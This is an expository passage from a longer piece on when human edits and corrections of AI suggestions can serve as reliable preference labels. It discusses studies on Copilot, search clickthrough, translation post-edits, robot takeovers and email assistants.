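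The paper does not discuss suggestions from an assistant, but an unseen suggestion fits its classes. An edit-derived pair assumes that the user chose between Tuesday at 3 pm and Thursday at 10 am. If the user considered only Thursday, the assumed choice set contains the real one. The case belongs to A2 if Thursday suits the user better, and the label is correct by luck. If Tuesday would have suited them better, it belongs to B2. Freedman and colleagues point out that B2 cannot produce a complete reversal as long as the person considered at least two options, because the assumed set then includes something worse than their choice. Here the user considered only one, so Thursday can be the worst option in the assumed set, and the label then reverses the user's preference.

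If the user also considered Wednesday at 4 pm, the assumed set lacks one of their options and includes one they never saw. This is case A3 or B3, and in B3 the label is again backwards. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set to reduce the damage. Preference training on pairs does the opposite, because it assumes a set of only two options, the fewest that allow a comparison.

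When the person didn't see the suggestion, the label is right only if their own choice was better than the assistant's. If the assistant's slot would have suited the user better in 60% of these cases, 60% of the labels are wrong, even though the user didn't misjudge anything. The share of wrong labels rises as assistants improve.

### Generated, displayed, read and considered

A suggestion can fail to enter the user's choice set in several ways. The system may generate it but never display it, for instance because the user has closed the suggestion panel. The system may display it without the user reading it. The user may also read it without considering it as an option, as when they skim a draft after deciding to phone the client instead. Software can easily log that it generated and displayed a suggestion, but the log contains at most indirect signs that the user read or considered it.

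*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied the code assistant GitHub Copilot as it worked in August 2022, when it offered code in grey text whenever the programmer paused. Copilot logged each suggestion it showed and each time the programmer accepted one, rejected one or browsed to an alternative. Typing anything that differed from the suggestion counted as a rejection, so a programmer who paused and then went on typing without ever looking at the grey text would be logged as having rejected it.

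Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing between log entries. The programmers labelled 3,137 segments, which involved 1,096 suggestions. One label, "Not Thinking", was for moments when the programmer was away from the keyboard or thinking about neither the suggestion nor the code. Another, "Deferring Thought For Later", was for accepting a suggestion before fully checking it. The labels are too coarse to measure reading directly because each segment got only one. If a programmer checked a suggestion and then typed new code in the same segment, the programmer was supposed to choose the label for writing.

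Programmers can have sensible reasons to accept code before reading it. Copilot showed its suggestions in grey text without syntax colouring, so some programmers accepted a suggestion to read it properly. When Copilot offered one line at a time, they might accept several lines and then judge them together. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a programmer has read a suggestion. Editing the suggestion afterwards is much better evidence, because it is hard to modify a line of code without looking at it.

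People are less likely to read all of a long suggestion. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 models write about 99 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, whereas a person reading ordinary English needs 200 to 340 milliseconds for each token. At those rates, a 300-token reply appears in about three seconds and takes 1 to 1.7 minutes to read. Experienced programmers also don't read everything in order. The paper cites earlier research in which experts looked more at the line that names a function and its inputs than at the code inside it.

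Su and colleagues tracked the eyes of 53 people reading three short Java programs. Each program appeared all at once, character by character, or in an order that showed the overall structure before the details. When code appeared gradually, people looked at fewer places and stayed on each for longer. The researchers had told everyone to expect questions about the code, so the study can't show how often people ignore code at work, but it does show that the way software reveals a text affects where even attentive readers look. A programmer who renames a generated function has surely read its name, but the new name is little evidence of what they think of the forty lines underneath.

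### Signs of reading in mouse and eye movements

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for signs of reading that ordinary computers could record. They paid 59 online workers to ask language models about unfamiliar topics and rate the answers, one at a time or in side-by-side pairs. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. The dataset covers 1,336 tasks.

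Workers had to rate every answer and spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. Even so, when Chang and colleagues grouped the reading patterns, people in one group barely read the response. Others read up to a point and then went back over what they had seen. On average, workers paid the most attention to the beginning of a response. People probably leave more text unread in ordinary use, where nobody asks them for a rating.

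Mouse activity is a more practical signal than eye tracking, since most people would not want an assistant to film them. But it was closely related to eye movement only on medium and long responses, which workers had to scroll, and only weakly related on short ones. A developer could therefore use scrolling to estimate how much of a long report someone had seen, but would learn little about whether they had seen a two-line calendar proposal.

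Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and eye movements reached 64%, compared with 63% without the eye data and 61% without the mouse data. How far a worker had read into an answer was one useful clue, because people tended to finish the answers they liked.

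That clue complicates any rule that discards suggestions the person did not finish reading. Someone who reads "Call on Tuesday" and stops may have ignored the rest, or may have seen enough to say no because they never take calls on Tuesdays. If they rejected it for that reason, the suggestion was in the choice set and the label is good. Keeping only fully read suggestions would remove many quick rejections and favour suggestions the person liked enough to finish. The workers' own ratings resolved the ambiguity in this study, but edit data contain no such ratings.

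### Comparing a choice only with what the person probably saw

The same problem arose earlier with search engines. A click on the third result might mean that the user found it better than the others on the page, but only if they had looked at the others. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues used an eye tracker to record which results students viewed before clicking as they answered ten questions with Google. The main phase of the study produced usable recordings from 29 students.

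People mostly read from the top. Before clicking on the third result, they had viewed the first in 74% of cases, the second in 83%, the fourth in 48%, the fifth in 22% and the sixth in 9%. If a developer compared the clicked result with every other result on the page, many comparisons would involve results the user had not viewed.

Joachims and colleagues therefore proposed a rule called "Click > Skip Above", under which a user prefers a clicked result to any unclicked result above it. If someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, the rule implies that they prefer 3 to 2, and 5 to both 2 and 4. It gives no preferences involving 6 or 7. Separately, five judges ranked the results by how promising they looked. The rule's preferences matched the judges' on 80.8% of the pairs for which the judges had a preference, compared with 89.5% agreement between judges.

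A different rule did slightly better at first, agreeing with the judges 84.1% of the time. It treats a clicked result as preferred to the one immediately below, if the user did not click on that one. But users view the result below a click only about half of the time, and the rule mostly repeats Google's own order, which was usually good. Joachims and colleagues calculated that the rule would score 62.4% for a user who blindly clicked on the first result every time. In a later phase, they secretly reversed Google's results for some participants. For that group, the rule agreed with the judges 70.0% of the time, compared with 83.0% for "Click > Skip Above". These later groups were small, with wide margins of error. Still, the example shows how labels on options that nobody looked at can seem accurate if something else makes them correct. The same could happen with edits if people's own versions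 are usually better than the assistant's, but the labels would stop seeming accurate when the assistant improved.

The study also found that people don't necessarily judge the results they see neutrally. Users viewed the top two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. When they clicked on just one of the two, they picked the better one in 19 of the 20 cases where judges preferred the first result, but in only 2 of the 7 where judges preferred the second. People trusted Google's order. Joachims and colleagues treat skipping a higher result as a deliberate decision because it goes against that trust. An edit is similar, because the person gives up a ready-made answer to make their own. This is a good argument for edit-derived pairs, provided that the person saw the ready-made answer.

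A preference also covers only the part that the person saw. Search users choose results from a title and a short extract. In the later phase, preferences inferred with the "Click > Skip Above" rule matched the judges' preferences 83.1% of the time when the judges rated those extracts, and 78.2% when they rated the full pages. The difference was not statistically significant for this rule alone, but most of the other rules showed a similar drop. Someone who overrides a draft email after seeing its first line in a notification has judged only that line.

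For edits, the closest equivalent of the rule is to pair the person's version only with suggestions they went through before writing it. The 2022 version of Copilot could offer up to three alternatives, one at a time, and logged each step from one to the next. If a programmer looked at two and then wrote their own code, there is no basis for labeling that code as preferred to the third.

### Testing for attention without watching anyone

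Eye trackers are rarely available, so it would help to infer attention from the choices themselves. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, worked out when this is possible. Economists traditionally conclude that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ if they choose $a$ when $b$ is also available. The paper points out that this assumes the person considered $b$. Without some knowledge of attention, we can't infer anything about preferences from choices, because the person may have overlooked everything except what they chose.

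Masatlioglu and colleagues add one assumption. If a person overlooks an option, removing it does not change which other options they consider. Let $S$ be the available options and $\Gamma(S)$ the ones the person considers. Then

$$\text{if } b \notin \Gamma(S), \quad \Gamma(S \setminus \{b\}) = \Gamma(S).$$

This holds for someone who does not know that $b$ exists, and for someone who reads only the first page of search results, since deleting an item from the second page does not change the first.

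The assumption allows a simple test. Suppose a person chooses $a$ when $b$ is available, but something other than $a$ when $b$ is removed. If they had overlooked $b$, they would have considered the same options both times and chosen $a$ again. So they must have considered $b$ and preferred $a$ to it.

The paper uses a supermarket example to show how someone can infer the wrong preference without such a test. A shop sells four products, and one shopper visits only the first aisle, which has room for two. She prefers $t$, $x$, $z$ and $y$, in that order. The shop puts $y$ and $z$ in the first aisle whenever it has them and places $t$ last. It cannot fit $x$ and $y$ in the same aisle. With everything in stock, she sees $y$ and $z$ and buys $z$. When $y$ sells out, $x$ takes its place and she buys $x$. When $z$ sells out too, $t$ takes its place and she buys $t$. Removing $y$ changed her choice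 from $z$ to $x$, so she prefers $z$ to $y$. Removing $z$ changed her choice from $x$ to $t$, so she prefers $x$ to $z$, and therefore $x$ to $y$. An observer who only counted purchases would see that she never buys $x$ while $y$ is in stock, but does buy $y$ when the shop has only those two, and would wrongly conclude that she prefers $y$ to $x$.

A developer could run a similar test by withholding the assistant's suggestion from a random share of requests. If users choose different times with suggestions than without them, at least some of them are paying attention to the suggestions. The test works better for groups of similar requests than for a single record, because no user makes the same decision twice under identical conditions. It also misses some attention, because a user who reads "Tuesday at 3 pm", dislikes it and picks the Thursday slot they would have picked anyway behaves exactly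 like one who never looked. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that their model has the same limit. If a person's choices are perfectly consistent, an observer cannot tell whether they considered everything or only what they chose.

With longer texts, a single record can sometimes show that the user saw the suggestion. If the final email keeps three of the assistant's sentences and changes the fourth, the user must have seen the draft, since they would hardly have written those three sentences word for word on their own. An email that shares no wording with the draft leaves the question open. The user may have disliked all of it or never opened it, and the developer needs to know which, because unread suggestions call for a better interface rather than new model weights. Masatlioglu and colleagues make this point about products that do not sell, where a company needs to know whether customers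 dislike the product or have not noticed it.

### Corrections of an older system

Translators see the machine's text when they correct it, but a company may later replace its translation system with a better one and still have years of corrections to the old system's output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation at Amazon, where collecting new corrections for every new model would cost too much.

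Such data involve three translations of the same sentence. The old system wrote $y_l$, the translator read it and corrected it to $y_w$, and the new model would write $y_b$ if asked. Because the translator saw $y_l$, the label that prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is still as reliable as when it was recorded. But the translator never saw $y_b$, so the data don't show whether they would have preferred $y_w$ to it.

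A correction also tends to resemble the text it started from. Dhaipule and colleagues compared 24,220 post-edits from English to Hindi with the output of both the old and new systems. They used translation edit rate, which is roughly the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the second text. The average was 0.426 between the post-edit and the old output, and 0.517 between the post-edit and the new one. The post-edit was closer to the old output in 55.3% of the segments and closer to the new output in 23.7%. The obvious explanation is that translators keep whatever they have no reason to change, although a translator working from scratch might also happen to write more like one system than the other. Many of the post-edits would have been different if the new system had supplied the first draft.

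Dhaipule and colleagues call the preferences *stale* when, for a fair number of sentences, the post-edit beats the new model's translation on a few aspects of quality and loses on all the others. The Hindi post-edits, for example, were better in style because translators had replaced formal, Sanskrit-derived words with the conversational ones the company's style guide requires. The new model made the same mistake as the old system, so it could still learn from these corrections.

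SFT would train the new model to copy the post-edits, including the ways they are worse than its own work. DPO doesn't explicitly rank the post-edit $y_w$ above the model's own better translation $y_b$, but it can widen the gap between $y_w$ and $y_l$ by making $y_w$ more likely, possibly at the expense of $y_b$.

StalePO, the method that Dhaipule and colleagues propose, uses the loss

$$\sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, -h(x,y_b)\big).$$

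Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are scores for the post-edit and the old output. Each is $\beta h$ plus a term that measures, token by token, how far the new model's predictions have moved from the reference model's. Lowering $\sigma(s_w)$ makes the post-edit less likely, while raising $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ raises its score relative to the old output's. At the start of training, both scores are zero and the two effects on the post-edit cancel, so only the old output becomes less likely. Once the old output's score has fallen below the post-edit's, the downward effect on the post-edit is stronger, so its probability tends to fall too, but by less. The last term penalises the model only when its own original translation becomes less likely than before. In effect, the model learns to avoid what the translators objected to without copying what they wrote.

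The new model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The Hindi training set had about 24,000 post-edits that another language model had selected because they modernised the style or tidied the punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each translation pass or fail on seven checks, including style, fluency and accuracy. The main measure was the share of 5,000 test segments that passed all seven. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

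| Training method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the token-by-token term | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 |
| Downward pull alone | +0.6 |
| Downward pull and anchor | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three parts) | +14.9 |

Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, but their table seems to support a slightly weaker claim, since two of the parts together produced half of the gain. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments and found a gain of 13.8 points, close to the automatic figure. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in Claude's evaluation and by 3.5 in the translators'. In their notes, the translators attributed most of this loss to short passages that the model had left in English. On English to Turkish, with about 10,000 unselected post-edits, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2, but no human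 checked those results.

Stale preferences may explain why DPO failed, but the experiment does not prove it. Testing that explanation would require a comparison with new post-edits of GPT-OSS's own translations, which Amazon did not collect. Each method was also trained only once, and Amazon did not disclose the absolute pass rates because of company policy, so a reader can't tell whether the 14.9-point improvement eliminated most of the failures or a small share of them.

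Old post-edits can mislead an evaluation too. When Dhaipule and colleagues scored the same models by how similar their output was to post-edits of the test sentences, SFT scored best on three of four measures. On BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, it gained 8.4 points. StalePO came last on three of the four, including BLEU. A model that writes the English word "enter" in Hindi letters, as the style guide requires, loses points because the old post-edit uses the formal Hindi word.

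Berger and colleagues also used corrections of other systems' translations, and SFT helped more there, perhaps because their model scored below the post-edits before training. Copying corrections makes sense when a model still translates worse than the correctors, and Dhaipule and colleagues recommend it then. They also say that StalePO doesn't help a model that already beats the post-edits in every respect. A developer who inherits old corrections therefore needs to judge them against the new model's output on at least a sample of sentences.

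## Were the suggestion and the person's action answers to the same decision?

A translator correcting a machine translation works from the same source sentence the machine did, however old the translation is. Much other work changes while people are doing it. A client writes back, a robot drops a towel, or a programmer decides to build something else. The person is then answering a different question from the one the system answered.

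Two versions are comparable when they match in four respects:

| | What must be the same | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | The state of the world in which each version begins | The client cancels Tuesday after the assistant has proposed it |
| Goal | What the person is trying to achieve | The assistant proposes a time for a call, but the user decides to settle the matter by email |
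| Available information | What the system and the person know | The client had already ruled out Tuesday by phone, and the assistant had no record of it |
| Span of action | How much each version covers | The assistant proposes one call, but the user books a weekly series |

The cancellation and the phone call may leave identical records, but they need different remedies. In the cancellation case, the suggestion was good when the assistant made it, so a developer can discard the pair or ask the model again with the new message in its context. In the phone call case, the suggestion was bad from the start, and the assistant needs a way to get the information the user has.

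A robot's software can record the robot's position and count its steps, so it can match the starting situation and the span automatically. The goal and the information are harder to match because they are partly in the person's head.

### A takeover with matched plans

PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), the headset system that Jiang and colleagues built for a robot arm, runs at 20 steps a second. Every 10 steps the robot plans its next 30, so each plan covers 1.5 seconds and the display changes every half second. This schedule continues during a takeover, when PHIL pairs the displayed plans with the robot's actual movements.

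Let $c$ be the robot's camera images, the position of its arm and its instruction. Let $A^-$ be the displayed plan and $A^+$ the 30 steps that followed. The imitation loss $\ell_\theta(A,c)$ measures how poorly the robot's model reproduces the movement $A$ in the context $c$, averaged over the 30 steps. The preference loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(A^-,c) - \ell_\theta(A^+,c)\big]\Big).$$

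The loss falls as the model becomes better at reproducing the correction than the plan. Both terms use the same $c$, and a movement's length gives it no advantage. Training also includes ordinary imitation of the original demonstrations.

Suppose the operator takes over just as a new plan appears and steers for 60 steps, or three seconds. The robot produces six plans in that time:

| Plan made at step | Steps it covers | How PHIL uses it |
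|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–29 | Rejected, paired with 30 human steps |
| 10 | 10–39 | Rejected, paired with 30 human steps |
| 20 | 20–49 | Rejected, paired with 30 human steps |
| 30 | 30–59 | Rejected, paired with 30 human steps |
| 40 | 40–69 | Rejected, paired with 20 human steps and 10 robot steps |
| 50 | 50–79 | Accepted at release, so not paired |

The takeover yields five pairs, and in one of them the robot performed a third of the "human" movement. Shorter takeovers can be worse. For example, a 15-step takeover produces a single pair, in which the robot performed half of the preferred side. The five pairs from the longer takeover also overlap heavily and depend on one decision to take over, so if the operator misjudged the situation, all five labels may be wrong.

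PHIL treats continued steering as a rejection of each new plan except the last. This is plausible while the plans still head for the wrong object, but less so near the end of a takeover. The operator has to judge a plan and then let go of a trigger. If this takes more than half a second, they may have been persuaded by the plan from step 40, which PHIL marks as rejected. An operator may also keep steering to finish a grasp, or because they have not looked at the newest plan.

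PHIL uses only plans made during the takeover, so no pair includes the plan that made the operator take over. That plan is the best evidence of rejection, but the robot had already begun to carry it out, so the steps that followed were partly the robot's own. PHIL excludes it to keep the two sides of each pair comparable.

Even in the four pairs with only human steps, the operator and the robot do not have exactly the same information. The operator sees the room directly, while the robot relies on its cameras. The operator can also adjust the movement throughout the 1.5 seconds, whereas the robot's plan was complete at the start. The difference is probably small over such a short time, unless something in the scene moves.

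### How much do the pairs contribute?

Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, a 2019 method in which a person takes over when they see fit and the robot learns to imitate their actions. PHIL raised average success from 44.0% to 70.3% with a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, and from 57.8% to 76.9% with X-VLA, a pretrained model that takes images and instructions as input. However, the HG-DAgger corrections came from operators without the headset, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the preview from that of the preference pairs.

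Further experiments with the diffusion policy separated the two. Each condition used five correction episodes and the smallest number of original demonstrations. The robot made 25 attempts at each of four tasks. The table shows average success across the tasks, calculated from the paper's results. The robot succeeded 16% of the time before it learned from corrections.

| Corrections collected | Imitation (HG-DAgger) | Preference pairs (PHIL) |
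|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

With the preview, training on preference pairs raised the success rate 14 points above that of imitation using the same human movements. Nearly all of the gain came from two tasks. Success rose from 40% to 68% on folding a towel and from 28% to 52% on cooking a carrot. There was one more successful attempt at putting a lemon in a drawer and no change on picking up a banana.

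Imitation with mixed data came within two points of the best result, and it does not require anyone to infer that the operator rejected a plan. Preference training on the same mixture did worse on average than no correction at all. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this result, but the two kinds of correction may conflict. Operators without the preview often had to undo a mistake, so their corrections favour backing up, while corrections made with the preview could favour moving ahead. With so few episodes, this is only a guess.

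The paper also shows that a robot can learn to recover from mistakes it has not made. Jiang and colleagues used imitation to train robots with each kind of correction, then counted unnecessary recovery movements in 120 successful attempts. They found 214 after training without the preview and 21 after training with it. The operators' recovery movements made sense after an error, but the robots reproduced them when nothing had gone wrong.

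### Carrying one correction into the future

PHIL compares movements only from positions that the robot reached. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, also apply a person's correction to situations that the robot was about to enter but never did.

In the driving experiments, the software predicts the car's path over the next 10 steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action, and draws this path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes control. Suppose the car is in state $s$, its proposed action is $a_n$ and the person's action is $a_h$. The method records $a_h$ as better than $a_n$ in $s$ and also in the first $L$ predicted states. The person never chose an action in those predicted states, because they steered the car onto a different path.

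Suppose the car is approaching a parked truck and the person steers gently left. A few tenths of a second further along the predicted path, a gentle left turn is probably still better than driving straight. After a full second, it may no longer avoid the truck, and the person would have braked instead. The label becomes less reliable the further along the path the method applies it.

But copying the label has a benefit too. A person who sees the danger early steers away early, so the training data would otherwise contain few examples from close to the truck. The robot may still get there when it drives alone. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a theorem. Under some technical assumptions, the gap between the person's expected performance and the robot's is at most on the order of

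$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error left over from imperfect training. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the copied pairs differ from those the person and the robot would have produced in each state. The term $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the robot visits on its own. Increasing $L$ generally raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$.

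The best value can lie in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\epsilon = 0$, $\delta_{\text{pref}} = 0.01L$ and $\delta_{\text{dist}} = 0.6/L$. The sum is then 0.70 for $L=1$, 0.35 for $L=4$ and 0.38 for $L=10$. In practice, developers have to choose $L$ by experiment, because the theorem leaves out constants that they would not know. In the driving simulator, success rose as $L$ increased from 2 to 4 steps (0.4 seconds), peaked there, and eventually fell at larger values. Cai and colleagues used six steps for a simulated robot arm that places a metal ring over a peg.

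With real people supervising, the trained car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. Both trained for 10,000 steps, with people controlling 2,900 of them for the first method and 4,900 for the second. All the experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the person always knows and performs the best correction.

Another set of experiments, with a trained driving model in place of the person, shows why imperfect copies can help. The full method reached 81% success, compared with 42% for imitating only the expert's real actions and 36% for imitating the copied actions in the predicted states. A preference label requires only that the gentle left turn be better than driving straight on, which can be true even if the turn is a poor action to imitate right next to the truck.

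This reverses the usual advice for an unseen suggestion, which treats only imitation as safe, not preference training. A copied preference label can still be correct after a small change in the situation if the person's action remains better than the suggestion. Training on the preferences alone reached only 4%, though, so imitating real corrections was still essential.

### Changes of goal and changes of mind

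In writing and coding, minutes or hours can pass between a suggestion and the person's final version. Someone may ask for a function that sorts customer records, accept it, and then rewrite it to remove duplicates. The final code suits the new goal better, but the programmer may have been happy with the sorting function.

A programmer's goal may often change between accepting a suggestion and editing it. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analysed 53,600 edits to code that programmers had accepted from an AI system. Of the recorded edits, 56% changed what the code did, for instance by adding methods or altering its logic. Only 14% improved the code's quality, for example by fixing syntax errors or adding comments. A change in what the code does may correct a misunderstanding, or it may be the next step in the programmer's work. The category does not distinguish these, so the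 56% is not an estimate of how often the goal changed.

Most edits came soon after acceptance, and their number dropped steeply after 15 minutes. A developer could use a time limit to exclude some edits that belong to later tasks, but a programmer can change direction within a minute or correct an old misunderstanding the next day.

Which version a developer stores also matters. Programmers usually kept nearly all of the AI's code or removed it completely. When their first edit was an attempt to customise the code, they later removed it in 23% of cases, more often than after other kinds of edit. In those cases, if the developer stores the version after the first edit, the label marks as better some code that the programmer soon abandoned. If the developer waits until the code is gone, the label can show only that no code was better than the suggestion, which may be because the programmer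 gave up on the feature.

People also change their minds while their goal stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models this with hyperbolic discounting, in which people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and the value falls fastest at the start. If a delay of $d$ days divides the value by $1+d$, then \$100 today is worth more than \$110 tomorrow, which counts as only \$55. But \$110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than \$100 in 30 days (\$3.44 against \$3.23). A person who prefers the larger amount a month in advance will switch to the smaller one when the day comes.

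In one of the paper's examples, someone sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. In another, a person chooses doughnuts two times out of three. A model that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. The paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

An assistant that plans a user's day faces the same problem. On Sunday the user approves a plan to write a report on Monday morning, and on Monday they edit the plan to answer emails instead. The edit shows what they wanted at 9 am on Monday, but it doesn't show that the assistant should stop scheduling time for reports, because the user may still want that time when they next plan a week.

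### Why new facts look like preferences

When the client cancels Tuesday, nearly everyone moves the call, including people who prefer Tuesdays. A developer who sees the user change the AI's suggestion from Tuesday to Thursday may conclude that the user likes Thursdays. The same change would be good evidence of a preference if both days had been possible.

A developer who suspects that the user knew something more can allow for it. Take the earlier user who considers both days, is equally likely to favour either by one point, and picks the one they favour with probability 0.73. If something has ruled out Tuesday, they pick Thursday either way. Let $q$ be the probability that this has happened without the developer's knowledge. By Bayes' rule,

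$$P(\text{user favours Thursday} \mid \text{user chose Thursday}) = \frac{q + 0.73\,(1-q)}{1+q}.$$

The developer's confidence falls from 73% at $q=0$ to 65% at $q=0.2$ and 58% at $q=0.5$. At $q=1$ it is 50%, and the developer learns nothing from the choice. Deriving pairs from edits assumes $q=0$ for every record.

More records do not solve the problem if the facts missing from them tend to favour the same option. If clients cancel Tuesdays more often than Thursdays, the labels will keep recording a preference for Thursday. The resulting model is sometimes useful anyway. If one client never works on Tuesdays, the assistant should stop proposing Tuesdays for that client, even though the user has no objection to the day, but it should not stop proposing them for everyone else the user calls.

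The person may also know less than the assistant. A user might move the call to Thursday without realising that Thursday is a public holiday in the client's country, which the assistant had taken into account. Evans and colleagues describe someone who takes a long route to the vegetarian café. The person may have been avoiding the doughnut shop, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Only the second explanation suggests that they like noodles, and an observer cannot tell which is right without knowing what the person believed. The paper's algorithm therefore estimates beliefs and preferences together, but it still often finds several explanations for the same few actions.

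PHIL suggests a way to deal with facts that do reach the system. It has the robot make a new plan from the current state instead of comparing the operator's movement with an old plan. A calendar assistant could similarly make a new proposal after receiving the client's cancellation. If it proposes Thursday at 10 am itself, no new preference is needed to explain the original edit. If it proposes Wednesday at 4 pm and the user still chooses Thursday, the two options are comparable. But the assistant would have to show the user the new proposal, or the pair would fail the visibility condition instead.

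### Corrections the system cannot explain

Sometimes the system has no way to represent the reason for a correction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot carrying a cup past a person, who pushes its arm away because it is too close. The robot measures its distance from the table but not from people. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay low.

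The standard way to learn from a push is close to the update in coactive learning. If $\Phi$ is the list of features of a path, such as its total height above the table, the robot changes its weights by

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

where $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_H$ is the path after the push and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because these weights measure cost. Any push that changes the height changes the weight on height, whatever the person meant by it.

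Bobu and colleagues use the person's effort to judge whether the robot can explain the push. If the person had wanted the arm lower, pushing straight down would have been the easiest way. A mostly sideways push wastes effort if height was the aim, which suggests that they wanted something else. Let $u$ be the actual push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot calculates the score

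$$b = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary. A high score means that the push was an efficient way to change something the robot knows about.

If the person pushes the arm in two dimensions, 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, then $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 10$. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, so $\lVert u^*\rVert^2 = 1$ and the score is $2/(2 \times 9) \approx 0.11$. If the sideways part is only 0.2 units, the score is $2/(2 \times 0.04) = 25$. The robot uses examples of pushes with known purposes to convert the score into a probability that the push concerned a feature in its model. It makes nearly the full update when that probability is high and almost no update when it is low.

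In a first experiment, 12 people pushed a robot arm to correct its height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. Scores were significantly higher when the robot had a measure of the feature they were correcting. In a second experiment, another 12 people corrected a robot that learned from their pushes. The new method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than the standard update did when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but the two methods did not differ significantly when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method.

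The idea might also apply to text, though these experiments do not test that. Suppose an assistant believes that the user moved the call because they prefer mornings. Changing "3 pm" to "10 am" would have satisfied that preference, but the user also changed the day. If Tuesday morning was free, the extra change suggests that something was wrong with Tuesday, and the assistant should be less confident that the user prefers mornings.

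The system can't infer from low confidence what the person did want. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which develops the approach further, acknowledges the same limit. The robot avoids learning to stay low, but it still doesn't learn to keep away from people.

### Learning the style and leaving out the dates

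DoubleAgents, Long and colleagues' assistant for seminar organisers, uses a simpler rule for emails. When a user edits a draft, a language model compares the two versions. If the changes concern format or style, it writes a short summary for use in later drafts, such as that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks". It ignores changes to content, such as specific dates. Its instructions also include "Do not infer motives."

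The rule makes sense because a new fact is much more likely to change a date than to change a sign-off. In the paper's example, the organiser corrects the date format and adds that his advisor recommended the speaker. Only the organiser knew about the recommendation, and repeating it to a speaker whom the advisor had never mentioned would be embarrassing.

The rule also discards real preferences about content. A user who moves a call because they like mornings has changed only the day and time, so the assistant would learn nothing from the edit. DoubleAgents partly makes up for this by letting users state such preferences directly in standing policies.

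The system is less cautious about edits to its plans and summarises every one, along with some background. In one example from its instructions, the user removed two people from an invitation list but kept others, including two faculty members. A model that reads this later could infer that the user prefers faculty, when the two people may have told the organiser in person that they were busy.

Ten people used DoubleAgents in simulated seminar planning on two consecutive days. One participant said they made fewer edits on the second day because the system had picked up their style. Average reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 on a seven-point scale, a drop just short of statistical significance. The study did not compare the system with a version that also learned from dates, so it cannot show how much the rule helped.

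When a message contains a new fact that no policy covers, such as a speaker wanting to present over Zoom, DoubleAgents stops and asks the organiser what to do, then turns the answer into a policy. Because the organiser states the preference directly, the system doesn't have to infer it from an edit. In a test on 100 messages written by GPT-5 and checked by the researchers, the detector that decides whether to ask was correct in 93% of cases when it had examples and the current policies, compared with 79% when it had neither. But it only checks speakers' messages, so if a speaker cancels by phone and the organiser changes the date in a draft, the detector has no message to flag.

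## Is the difference large enough to mean anything?

A user changes "\$1,000" to "\$10,000" in an assistant's price quote for a client, which adds one character. Another user changes "Please send the signed contract by Friday" to "Could you get the signed contract to us by Friday?" That takes five word insertions and substitutions, but the client will do the same thing either way. Both users saw the suggestion and had the same facts as the assistant, but the price edit matters far more. Edit distance is the easiest way to decide which edits are worth learning from, but here it would pick the contract edit.

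Comparing meanings works better. A language model asked what changed should recognise the contract request as a paraphrase and notice the extra zero. A single similarity score is more likely to miss the zero, because the two quotes share their subject and nearly all their words. Comparing meanings also misses tone. A user who always replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks" has a real preference, even though the two phrases mean much the same.

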